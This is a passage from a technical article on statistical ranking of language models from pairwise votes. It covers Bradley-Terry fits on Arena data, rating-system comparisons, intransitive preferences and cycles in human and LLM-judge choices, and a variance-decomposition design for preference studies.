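| 100 | 1,000 | 93 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 36 | 55% |
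| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 51% |

The fit depends mainly on the results against C when there are few direct votes. As the number of direct votes grows, the fit moves closer to the even direct record, and its errors on the other matchups get larger.

Tang, Wang and Jin give an example in which the schedule alone reverses the order of two players. The second of five players would beat the third 60% of the time and does at least as well as the third against everyone else, but the two never meet. The second faces the strongest player, to whom it nearly always loses, and the fourth, whom it beats 70% of the time. The third faces only the weakest player and wins 99% of those games. The fitted model ranks the third player ahead of the second by 3.7 in log-odds, which implies that it would beat the second 98% of the time.

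In a simulation of 10,000 such games, the intervals for the two scores were far apart, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong ranking. More games on the same schedule would only narrow the intervals around the same wrong scores.

This doesn't make raw win rates a better basis for ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that averaging them treats all wins equally, which is unfair when some models face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for opponent strength, and if its assumptions hold, the choice of which models to pair and how often affects only the precision of the scores. Han, Luo and Xu prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) that the scores then approach their true values under a wide range of such pairing schedules.

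The error bound for a pair of models depends partly on the pair's effective resistance, a quantity borrowed from electrical circuits. Votes between two models act like wires connecting them, and more votes mean less resistance. Suppose A, B and C are about equally strong, with 1,000 votes between A and C and 1,000 between C and B. The two connections in a row have twice the resistance of one, so they provide as much information about A against B as 500 direct votes. But this indirect evidence is only as reliable as the assumption that C is a fair basis for comparing A and B.

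### What the scores estimate when the model is wrong

Even when its assumptions fail, a Bradley-Terry fit estimates the scores that best predict votes in a chosen population of prompts and model pairs. The best scores have the lowest average cross-entropy, which for each vote is minus the logarithm of the probability of that vote under the scores. Chiang and colleagues defined Arena's scores this way in 2024, using a population in which every pair of models is equally common.

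Arena doesn't sample all pairs equally often, so Chiang and colleagues weighted each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance. In the table above, this weighting would give A a 36-point lead in every row. They also calculated the confidence intervals with a "sandwich" formula, which remains valid in large samples even when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. LMArena later added a reweighting feature to its ranking program to treat models with fewer battles fairly.

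Tang, Wang and Jin prove that when every pair of models has equal weight, the scores rank models in the same order as their average win rates. Two models with equal scores therefore win equally often against the field as a whole. That is a reasonable definition of being equally good, but the two models may not split the votes evenly against each other. Whether two models score equally also depends on which other models are in the field, including old and weak ones that a buyer would never consider.

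### Methods that start from the target

Some recent methods define the target first and then look for the best way to estimate it. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, begin with the win probability of every pair on every prompt, without assuming any formula for it. They calculate a score from those probabilities and average it over prompts. A user can choose among several scores:

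- the average win rate against all other models, also called the Borda score;
- rank centrality, the share of time that an imaginary user would spend on each model while switching between models according to people's preferences;
- a Bradley-Terry score, which finds the scores that come closest to the log-odds on each prompt.

This Bradley-Terry score averages log-odds across prompts, while Arena's fit pools votes, so a pair can be even by one measure and not the other. If A leads by 3 log-odds on a quarter of prompts and trails by 1 on the rest, its average lead is zero, but it wins only 44% of the votes. The results differ because averaging log-odds gives more weight to prompts where one model almost always wins. The 44% is the relevant figure for a buyer who wants to know which model users will choose more often.

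Nobody can observe the win probability on every prompt, so Frauen and colleagues train a machine-learning model to predict it. They then correct its predictions with the actual votes, giving more weight to votes from pairs that are rarely compared. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the correction reduced the error of the Bradley-Terry scores from 0.62 to 0.25. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores in 9% of runs without the correction and 90% with it.

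A version that assumed the Bradley-Terry model did best when the model was correct, but did worse than the flexible version when it wasn't. On votes from 32,980 Arena prompts, all three scores gave rankings broadly similar to an earlier published ranking, though the Bradley-Terry ranking differed from it most.

Arena's rankings are still uncertain enough that, in October 2026, the first-placed model on its maths leaderboard could have ranked anywhere from 1 to 29. Sargent and colleagues estimate the same quantity as Arena, but use an LLM judge to reduce the number of human votes needed. Their method, PP-Rank, has the judge predict preferences on a large set of prompts without human votes. It then compares the judge with people on the prompts that do have votes, and subtracts the judge's average error. If the judge's predictions aren't useful, the method gives them little weight.

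They tested PP-Rank on ten models with 10,000 simulated human votes and 30,000 further prompts that only the judge had assessed. The simulated website mostly compared the five models then leading. Without weights to correct for this, the 90% interval for at least one of the 45 score differences contained the true value in only 40% of runs. With weights, the lowest rate for any difference was 88%. Adding the judge's predictions narrowed the intervals by 19%, about as much as collecting 50% more votes would.

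The gain may be smaller with real people. Sargent and colleagues generated the "human" votes with another language model trained to score answers, and an LLM judge may agree more often with another model than with a person. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applied an earlier method of this type to real Arena votes on 20 models, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The improvement was equivalent to having 20% to 25% more human votes.

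Cheaper votes would make it easier to estimate a close pair's scores precisely, but the added precision wouldn't show why the pair is close. If two models are even because one is better at code and the other at prose, more votes would only narrow the intervals around their equal scores.

### How well the scores predict votes

Tang, Wang and Jin tested the Bradley-Terry model on 1,493,621 Arena votes involving 129 language models. They used half the votes to construct extra predictors and checked whether these improved the fit on the other half, which they shouldn't if Bradley-Terry is right. The first set of predictors gave no evidence against Bradley-Terry. A second set, which allowed a language model to do better against some opponents than others, improved the fit ($p=0.001$). Bradley-Terry also failed on all seven games tested, including chess, tennis and Go.

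With over a million votes, a test can detect errors too small to matter, so the researchers also had five rating systems predict each vote from the votes before it. They measured the average cross-entropy, which is 0.693 for someone who always predicts 50%. On Arena's votes, three systems with one rating per model scored between 0.660 and 0.661. The two more flexible systems predicted no better. The one with several numbers per model scored 0.661, and the one that used only the past record of each pair scored 0.662.

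In sports with fewer games per player, one rating per player was clearly better than pair records. Its cross-entropy on tennis was 0.624, against 0.682 for pair records, because most pairs of players had met too rarely for their records to be informative. Tang, Wang and Jin divide a system's error into the part that comes from how badly its formula fits the data and the part that comes from still learning. A simple system fits a little worse but learns much faster.

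These results suggest that one score per model summarizes Arena's pooled votes well. The assumption that win rates are the same on every prompt is a bigger source of error, since Frick and colleagues' prompt-by-prompt scores predicted votes much better than the ordinary leaderboard did.

The fit can also predict well on average but give misleading scores for a particular pair. If it predicts 55% for a pair that is really even, the cross-entropy on that pair's votes rises by only 0.005. If one vote in ten came from such a pair, the overall figure would rise by 0.0005, less than most of the differences between the five systems.

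Studies differ on which rating system is best. The table's first column is from Tang, Wang and Jin. The second is from Tang and colleagues' study of draws, and gives the accuracy of predictions on votes about images, with a draw as a possible outcome. The last two are from *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), and give F1 scores, which measure correct predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems were tested on 244,978 Arena votes and on 2,858 votes from SLAM, a smaller evaluation in which every model had about the same number of comparisons.

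| Rating system | Cross-entropy on Arena (lower is better) | Accuracy on image votes | F1 on Arena | F1 on SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.6607 | 42.8% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko or Glicko-2 | 0.6602 | 46.9% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| TrueSkill | 0.6611 | 47.2% | – | – |
| Bradley-Terry | – | 47.0% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Markov chain (similar to rank centrality) | – | – | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Elo ratings depend heavily on a setting, $K$, that controls how far each vote moves them. With $K=32$, a single vote between two equally rated models opens a gap of 32 points. The ratings also depend on the order of the votes, so two models can have equal ratings one day and different ratings the next. Chiang and colleagues cited greater stability as a reason for Arena's switch from Elo to Bradley-Terry in December 2023.

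Daynauth and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry overestimated strong models in Arena's uneven data. Their university's summary, Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*, therefore recommends Glicko when models have very different numbers of comparisons. The evidence for this is mixed. Bradley-Terry did about as well as Glicko-2 in the study of draws, and Daynauth and colleagues found that it kept more of the order in the original votes than any other system. When A usually beat B and B usually beat C, Bradley-Terry ranked the three in that order in 77% of cases on Arena, compared with 68% for Elo and 57% for Glicko. The F1 scores are hard to compare with the other columns because they probably describe how well each system predicted the usual winner of a pair. An F1 of 0.90 is too high for predictions of single votes, since the better systems in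 the study of draws picked the winner in only about 61% of text votes that weren't draws.

The best reason to compare two models by their scores is that direct votes are scarce. In the third-opponent example, the fit puts A 36 Elo points ahead even though the direct record is even. That error is substantial, but an even split of 100 direct votes has a margin of error of 69 points, so the scores could still be the better guide. With 1,000 direct votes, the margin falls to 22 points and the direct record becomes more trustworthy than the scores.

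## Intransitive preferences

If people prefer model A to model C, and model C to model B, one would expect them to prefer A to B. Preferences that fit this pattern are transitive. Votes on language models don't always fit it, so A and B can split their head-to-head votes 50-50 even though A beats C and C beats B.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Raters disagree and sometimes change their minds, so researchers define transitivity using win rates. $P_{AB}$ is A's win rate against B. Suppose that A beats C and C beats B, each more than half the time.

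- Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat B at least half the time: $P_{AB}\ge\tfrac12$.
- Strong stochastic transitivity, which every rating system based on score differences implies, requires more: $P_{AB}\ge\max(P_{AC},P_{CB})$.

Suppose A beats C 60% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A beats B 50% of the time. These results satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat B at least 50% of the time, but violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires at least 60%. From the first two rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts odds of $1.5\times1.5=2.25$ for A against B, a win rate of 69%.

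If A's win rate against B dropped to 49%, the results would also violate the weak form, because A would beat C, C would beat B, and B would beat A. No ranking can agree with all three results in this cycle.

Some definitions also apply these rules when a win rate is exactly 50%. Under those definitions, the example already breaks the weak form, because B does at least as well as A and A beats C, yet B loses to C. This rarely matters in practice, since we can't establish that a win rate is exactly 50% from any number of votes.

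### Where cycles come from

Majorities can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century work on church elections. The Marquis de Condorcet formalised it in 1785. The simplest case has three groups of raters:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
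|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If the groups are the same size, two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

Two of the models can tie when the groups differ in size. Suppose half the raters belong to group 2 and a quarter to each of the others. A and B then tie at 50%, although B beats C 75% of the time and C beats A 75% of the time. Half the raters rank B first and A last, so a company choosing among all three models would have good reason to prefer B, but the votes between A and B alone don't show this.

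*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulates random mixes of the six possible orderings of three options, and about 6% of the mixes produce a cycle. Cycles can be much more common when the "voters" measure unrelated things. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats six measures, including accuracy, running time and output length, as voters, and finds a cycle among language models in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. A subject counts if any three of the six measures produce a cycle among any three models, so the number is high partly because there are many combinations to check.

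A single rater can also have cyclic preferences by comparing different pairs on different qualities. For example, a rater might pick the more accurate answer when the accuracy scores differ by at least 2 points, and the clearer one otherwise.

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 9 |

A rater might prefer answer B to answer A, and C to B, for their clarity, but prefer A to C because A is much more accurate. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied intransitive choices of this kind in 1969. If half the raters choose this way and the other half always pick the more accurate answer, A and B each win half their comparisons, as do B and C, but A beats C every time.

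*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes test sets of 216 to 363 cycles each. The researchers built the cycles from existing ratings by choosing which quality to compare for each pair of answers, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another. The test sets therefore show that ordinary answers differ in ways that make cycles possible, but not that raters switch qualities from pair to pair.

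### Chains of even results

Indifference needn't be transitive either. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce pointed out in 1956 that A and B can seem alike, and B and C can seem alike, while A is clearly better than C. In the threshold model of ties, this happens when the gaps between A and B and between B and C are each too small to notice, but the combined gap between A and C is large enough.

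This matters to a company that compares each new version of a model only with the one before it. Suppose users dislike long answers, and each version writes answers 5% longer than the last. Users don't notice the difference between a 300-word answer and a 315-word one, so the votes split evenly at every step. After ten updates, a 300-word answer would have grown to about 490 words, and most users would prefer the original version. More votes on neighbouring versions wouldn't reveal the problem, because users really are indifferent between them.

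Small differences that users do notice can also add up. Suppose each version wins 49% of votes against its predecessor. With enough votes, every update would pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the tenth update would win only 40% of votes against the original, or 31% if each version won 48%, the edge of the margin. Comparing every new version with the original as well as with its predecessor would reveal both kinds of decline.

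Human raters who see a difference between two versions of one model seem to agree on the winner more than the models' scores imply. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from 2023 and 2024. With ties dropped, votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). The multiplier applies to the log-odds, so a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, while 50% stays at 50%. A plausible explanation is that two versions share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so votes depend on the few details that changed.

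Versions of the same model also tied more often than unrelated models did, in 44% of votes compared with 35%. When Bakshi and colleagues kept all the ties and used Davidson's model, the multiplier fell to 1.21. Comparing an update directly with the old version is therefore a more sensitive test than comparing their leaderboard scores, though it can't detect changes that voters don't notice.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

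A set of win rates can be partly consistent with a ranking and partly cyclic. The Hodge decomposition measures how much of each is present. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) explains how to use it for ranking.

The calculation can start from the log-odds of each result, $y_{ij}=\log\big(P_{ij}/(1-P_{ij})\big)$, which are zero for an even pair. It splits them into a difference between two scores and a cyclic remainder:

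$$y_{ij}=(s_i-s_j)+c_{ij}$$

The best scores minimize the sum of the squared remainders. If every pair has equal weight, a model's score is its average log-odds against all the models, counting zero against itself.

In the opening example, A beats C 60% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A and B are even. A 60% win rate has log-odds of 0.405.

1. A's score is $(0+0.405)/3=0.135$. C's wins and losses cancel, so its score is 0, and B's is −0.135.
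2. The log-odds around the loop from A to C to B and back to A add up to $0.405+0.405+0=0.81$. If a ranking explained everything, they would add up to zero.
3. Each of the three results gets an equal share of that total, 0.27, as its cyclic part.

| Result | Log-odds | Part explained by the ranking | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 0.405 | 0.135 | 0.27 |
| C against B | 0.405 | 0.135 | 0.27 |
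| B against A | 0 | −0.27 | 0.27 |

The ranking part gives A a lead of 47 Elo points over B, which alone would give A a 57% win rate against B. The cyclic part gives B an equal advantage, so the two models split the votes evenly. A is still the better model by its record against the other two models.

With more than three models, the cyclic part can include longer loops that don't break down into cycles of three. This can happen when people compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, but never A with C or B with D, because no three models have all been compared with each other. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) notes that the right choice of pairs avoids this problem, and comparing every pair is enough. If most of the inconsistency comes from cycles of three, *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* suggests trusting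 the order of models that are far apart in the ranking, but not the order of close ones.

### Cycles that appear by chance

Three equally good models can appear to form a cycle by chance. Each of the three comparisons is equally likely to favour either model, which gives eight equally likely combinations of winners. Six of them fit a ranking and two are cycles, so the chance of an apparent cycle is one in four. If the models are exactly equal, this chance is the same with 101 votes per pair as with 100,001.

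If the models differ slightly in strength, collecting more votes makes false cycles less common. Suppose A is 10 Elo points ahead of B, and B is 10 points ahead of C. With 100 votes on each pair, the results will look cyclic about 21% of the time. With 1,000 votes on each pair, this falls to about 5%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero.

The top 15 models on a leaderboard form 455 groups of three. If all 15 were equally good, about 114 of those groups would appear to be cycles by chance, so anyone who searches for cycles among close models will find some.

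When two models are evenly matched, a real inconsistency can also appear as a cycle in one test and not in the next. In the example above, A reliably beats C and C reliably beats B, but chance decides whether A or B gets more votes. B would come out ahead in about half of all tests, completing a cycle, and A would come out ahead in the rest, which fits the ranking A, C, B.

The total around the loop is a more stable measure. Its standard error is about $\sqrt{12/n}$ when all three pairs are fairly close and each has $n$ decisive votes. With 100 decisive votes per pair, the standard error is 0.35, so the total of 0.81 is 2.3 standard errors from zero. This is the third-opponent test in another form. A significant total shows that one score per model can't explain the results. Proving that the majorities form a cycle is harder, because each of the three leads must also be significant.

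### How often LLM judges contradict themselves

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to judge answers to about 800 prompts from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. The answers came from 20 models, including one of the judges. Each judge compared each pair of answers four times, twice in each order. The researchers averaged the judge's probability of choosing each answer and called the result a tie if the average was between 47.5% and 52.5%.

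They chose groups of three models with large or small gaps between them, and counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent. These are the results for the stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo:

| Models compared | Inconsistent, counting near-even results as ties | Inconsistent, with no ties |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.25% |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96% | 1.24% |
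| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98% | 0.99% |
| All three close | 8.45% | 2.86% |

The middle column includes Luce's pattern, in which A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Almost all the cases in the last column are full cycles. Both rates are highest when all three models are close, but even then full cycles are far less common than the 25% expected if each comparison were decided by a coin flip.

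Nearly all the inconsistencies came from comparisons that were difficult for the judge. Among the three close models, the judge gave the same verdicts in both orders on 217 prompts, and its preferences were inconsistent on only one of these. Its preferences were inconsistent on 67 of the remaining prompts, where the order changed at least one verdict. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering raised the total from 68 to 153.

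The weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts when ties were counted, but on no more than 2% when they were excluded. It chose mainly by the position of the responses, so averaging its judgments over both orders left many near-even results. Its low rate of full cycles doesn't show that it judged well, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 models. A cycle appeared when they used one verdict per prompt in random order instead of four, which suggests that noise caused it. They also report that GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72% and GPT-4o won 68%. With about 800 prompts, that four-point difference could be chance.

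Rates from other studies are hard to compare with these because they count different things. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when they judge long answers to questions. The study compares A with B and B with C, then excludes groups in which B wins both, because no result between A and C could create a cycle. A judge choosing at random would therefore produce cycles in 33% of the remaining groups, compared with 25% of all groups. If the study also excludes groups in which B loses both, the random rate would be 50%.

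Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, report a much higher figure, 67.96%, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to any inconsistent group, and a single tie can put several answers in such a group. If a judge prefers A to B and B to C but calls A and C a tie, all three answers count toward the figure.

In *Close and Sort*, Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) look for the best single ranking when a judge's preferences contain cycles. They tested their method on 3,600 small sets of LLM judgments, each covering seven models and five questions. On the sets with a cycle, the method's average shortfall from the best possible ranking was 44% smaller than that of ranking by average win rate. With only five questions per set, many of those cycles could be due to chance.

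Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted cycles in a different task, in which language models decided which homeless households or emergency patients should get help first. If there are $n$ people, every pair has one result, and person $i$ wins $s_i$ comparisons, the number of cycles is

$$T=\binom{n}{3}-\sum_i\binom{s_i}{2}$$

The formula works because every group of three that isn't a cycle has exactly one member who beats the other two.

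Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of cyclic groups stayed about the same as the lists grew, whereas in a Bradley-Terry simulation it fell towards zero. This is weak evidence that the judges depart from the Bradley-Terry model, because the simulated lists grew by adding people with ever more extreme scores, while the shorter real lists were random samples from one long list. A random sample has, on average, the same share of cyclic groups as the full list, whatever causes the cycles.

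### Several consistent orderings in one model

A language model might contradict itself because it switches between several orderings, each internally consistent. If it uses two orderings equally often, and they rank A and B differently, it will choose each half the time. With three orderings, a single model can produce a Condorcet cycle, in which it usually prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Chawla and colleagues tested this idea on seven open-weight language models. The models did the choosing, so the results concern their preferences, not people's preferences between models. They chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two cities, the isotope with the longer half-life, and which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

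The researchers first compared the number of strong transitivity violations with the number expected from a single ordering plus independent random noise. Nearly every combination of model and task had significantly more violations than expected. They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry orderings. In most cases, the mixture predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives.

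Several orderings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third in two of its orderings of US cities by population, but 41st out of 50 in its most common ordering. Denver actually ranks 19th, so this looks like confusion about a fact. In human answers to the moral dilemmas, the method found one ordering that favors protecting children and pregnant women (59% of comparisons) and another that favors protecting high-status people such as doctors and executives (26%), which do seem to reflect different values. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors shared between comparisons could produce similar patterns, and that they have no independent confirmation of the orderings.

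### Cycles in human votes

Few studies have measured transitivity in human votes about language models. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines four sets of Arena win rates, covering text, image generation, image understanding and web search. Strong transitivity failed in all four, and weak transitivity failed in the two sets involving images.

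The reported cycle in image generation has narrow margins. Model B beats D 52% of the time, D beats C 52%, and C beats B 51%. These three and a fourth model, E, all have win rates between 48% and 52% against one another. If the four models were equal, each of the four possible groups of three would have a one-in-four chance of showing a cycle. Chance alone would therefore produce one apparent cycle on average. An 80% chance of confirming the 51% result alone would require about 19,600 decisive votes between B and C.

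In image understanding, Gharat and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash beats Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beats Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beats Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of these three leads needs to be checked against its margin of error. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also reports a cycle, among three low-ranked models in an early set of 33,000 Arena conversations. The set covers 20 models, so each pair has only about 174 votes on average, and a typical near-even result has a margin of error of at least 7 points.

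A better test is whether allowing for cycles helps predict new votes. Bakshi and colleagues tested statistical models that can represent cycles because they give each language model several numbers instead of one. On new votes, these statistical models lowered the average cross-entropy by at most 0.0002 from about 1.05, the value for Bradley-Terry scores with ties included. They did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs of language models left out of the fit.

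Cycles between whole models therefore seem to have almost no effect on Arena's pooled votes. This fits Tang, Wang and Jin's finding that departures from Bradley-Terry were statistically detectable but didn't help more flexible rating systems predict votes. Cycles within one person's preferences could still be common, but Arena's votes can't show them because each user sees only two answers at a time and rarely compares every pair among three answers to the same prompt.

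## Measurements that tell the explanations apart

The situations that produce a 50% win rate lead to different results when people vote again or when several people judge the same answers. One study can collect both kinds of votes.

### One study design

The study starts with prompts that resemble the buyer's own use, and one answer from each model to each prompt. It has six features:

1. Several raters judge each pair of answers.
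2. Each rater judges some pairs again later, with the sides swapped.
3. A few pairs consist of the same text twice.
4. Raters can call a tie.
5. Raters who pick a winner also report whether their preference is slight or strong.
6. Other raters score each answer on its own, without seeing its rival.

Showing raters the same pair of answers again with the sides swapped helps distinguish a preference for one answer from a habit of picking one side. *BayesJudge* (2026), a statistical method for comparing human and LLM judgments, shows that votes collected in only one order can't separate the two. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer will contradict every earlier vote when the sides are swapped, so agreement well below 50% between the original and repeat votes points to a position habit.

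LLM judges need this check too. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, eight LLM judges gave inconsistent verdicts in an average of 31% of cases when the answers were swapped. Even the most stable judge was inconsistent in 24%.

The identical-pair test works better with text than with crisps, because careful readers can see that two answers are identical. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured how alike models' answers are, and its raters gave identical pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 judgments. A rater who often picks a winner between identical answers is therefore probably not reading them.

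Recording how strongly people prefer a response helps identify votes they may not repeat. In the retest described in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated "slightly better" choices much less often than "much better" ones. The researchers then tested their preference-prediction model only on the "much better" votes.

### What each situation predicts

In the split by task, A wins 80% of votes on each coding prompt, so two raters agree on a coding prompt $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time. They agree equally often on prose prompts, where A wins 20% of votes. In the split by taste, firm supporters of A and B are equally common, so two raters agree 50% of the time.

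The table gives the predictions for all five situations. The agreement figures include only decisive votes.

| Situation | Tie share, compared with identical pairs | Same rater, same pair again | Two raters, same pair | Same rater, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | Lower | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Split by task | Lower | 68% | 68% | 50% |
| Split by taste | Lower | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Mostly ties | Similar, and high | 50% | 50% | 50% |
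| Random clicking | Similar, and low | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the split by task, the 50% in the last column is an average. A rater's votes agree 68% of the time on two coding prompts but only 32% of the time on a coding prompt and a prose prompt. Sorting the prompts by topic would reveal the pattern.

When 90% of votes are ties, the tie share is the useful measurement, and the agreement figures are almost impossible to measure. If ties occur independently, both votes are decisive in only one repeat in 100, so 1,000 repeats would provide about ten usable pairs.

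Random clicking and the toss-up produce the same agreement figures, but pairs of identical answers distinguish them. Raters who read the answers will call most identical pairs a tie and pick a winner more often when the answers differ, while raters who click left or right without reading will pick a winner in both cases.

The table assumes that raters sometimes change their choice when they see the same two answers again, which may not be true. If A writes the better answer to 80% of coding prompts and every rater can tell which answer is better, the two 68% figures become 100%. A toss-up can also produce 100% agreement on each pair if chance decides which model writes the better answer.

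Sampling new answers to the same prompts shows whether model A won because it is better at the task or because it got lucky. If A is better, it will tend to win again, but if it was lucky, its new answer is as likely to lose as to win. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separated two sources of noise in model comparisons, the choice of questions and the variation in a model's answers to the same question. The variation in answers was typically the larger source.

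### From agreement to shares of variance

Real results will usually be a mixture of the five situations. A variance calculation shows how much each source contributes.

Suppose 10 raters each judge the same 100 pairs of answers twice. They cast 2,000 votes, with no ties, and each model wins 1,000. The votes agree at these rates:

- 80% when the same rater judges the same pair again (1,000 comparisons of two votes);
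- 62% when two raters judge the same pair (18,000 comparisons);
- 55% when one rater judges two different prompts (198,000 comparisons).

Count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, and write each vote as a sum:

$$v=\tfrac12+\text{prompt}+\text{rater}+\text{interaction}+\text{error}$$

The prompt term is how much raters in general favour A's answer to that prompt. The rater term is how much the rater favours A across prompts. The interaction is the rater's particular reaction to that pair of answers, and the error is whatever changes when the rater judges the pair again.

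When the overall preference rate is 50%, two votes that share a fraction $s$ of their variance agree with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12 s$, as in the beta-binomial model, so an agreement rate $a$ gives $s=2a-1$. Votes from two raters on the same pair share only the prompt term, votes from one rater on two prompts share only the rater term, and repeat votes from one rater on the same pair share everything except the error.

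| Source | Calculation | Share of variance | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 × 0.62 − 1 | 24% | 17% to 34% |
| Rater | 2 × 0.55 − 1 | 10% | 4% to 34% |
| Interaction | (2 × 0.80 − 1) − 0.24 − 0.10 | 26% | 21% to 31% |
| Error | 2 × (1 − 0.80) | 40% | 35% to 45% |

The calculation assumes that unrelated votes agree exactly half the time. Here, votes by different raters on different prompts agree 49.3% of the time, and correcting for this moves each share by less than two points.

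When people vote again, 60% of the variance persists, so the votes are not pure chance. If the pattern across prompts holds when the models generate new answers, the 24% from prompts is a good reason to look for topics where one model does better. The 10% from raters means that a typical person's win rate for A is about 16 points from 50%. The interaction between prompts and raters is larger than either. It could arise if some people prefer A's code and B's prose while others prefer the reverse. In that case, neither choosing one model for each topic nor choosing one for each person would suit everyone.

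This conclusion depends on the repeats. With one vote per rater and prompt, interaction and error would merge into a single share of 66%, and nobody could tell lasting individual tastes from inconsistent voting. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) notes this limit in its design, which had one observation for each combination of conditions. It also found some negative variance estimates, which can occur by chance when the true value is near zero, and followed the usual practice of reporting them as zero.

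### How precise the shares are

The rater share is the least certain because it depends on ten people. More prompts would barely narrow its range. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly argues that when the LLM judges scoring a benchmark differ in which systems they favour, only adding judges, not test items, reduces the resulting error.

Showing that raters differ is easier than measuring how much. If all ten raters liked A equally, the estimated rater share would almost always be below 1%, so an estimate of 10% is convincing evidence of some difference. Simulation is a good way to find such a threshold. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), which used repeated measurements to study AI models' own preferences, ran its calculation on simulated data in which the measurement method had no effect. This showed how large a share could appear by chance.

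The same study is poor at estimating the win rate. The variance of the average vote is

$$\frac{0.060}{100}+\frac{0.025}{10}+\frac{0.065}{1{,}000}+\frac{0.100}{2{,}000}\approx0.0032$$

where the four terms come from prompts, raters, interaction and error. The margin of error is 11 percentage points, about the same as for 78 independent votes. Most of it comes from having only ten raters.

A better design for 2,000 votes would have 200 raters cast ten each, spread over 200 prompts, with one of the ten a repeat. With the same variances, the margin of error on the win rate falls to about 4 points, and the rater share is also accurate to within about 4 points. The error share becomes less precise, accurate only to within about 11 points, because it is measured from just 200 repeats.

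Having only ten raters is less of a problem if theirs are the only preferences that matter, as with a company's ten editors. The margin of error is then about 5 points, since the study doesn't have to generalise to anyone else. Yu and colleagues designed their judge model for this situation, where the panel is fixed and information grows as its members make more comparisons.

Collecting more votes doesn't average out the effect of a design choice that stays the same throughout the study. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random sources of variation, which shrink as a study grows, from fixed choices such as the model or the scoring method. In a preference study, telling raters to choose the "most helpful" answer is a fixed choice. A different instruction might favour the other model, and the only way to find out is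 to try it on some of the raters.

### Studies that used parts of this design

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* had seven readers judge all 60 pairs of stories, with no ties and no repeats. Two readers preferred the same story 51.9% of the time. By the formula above, differences between pairs account for about 4% of the variance. Judging by the variances in the paper, readers' general leanings towards one model probably account for more, roughly 5% to 13% depending on the models compared.

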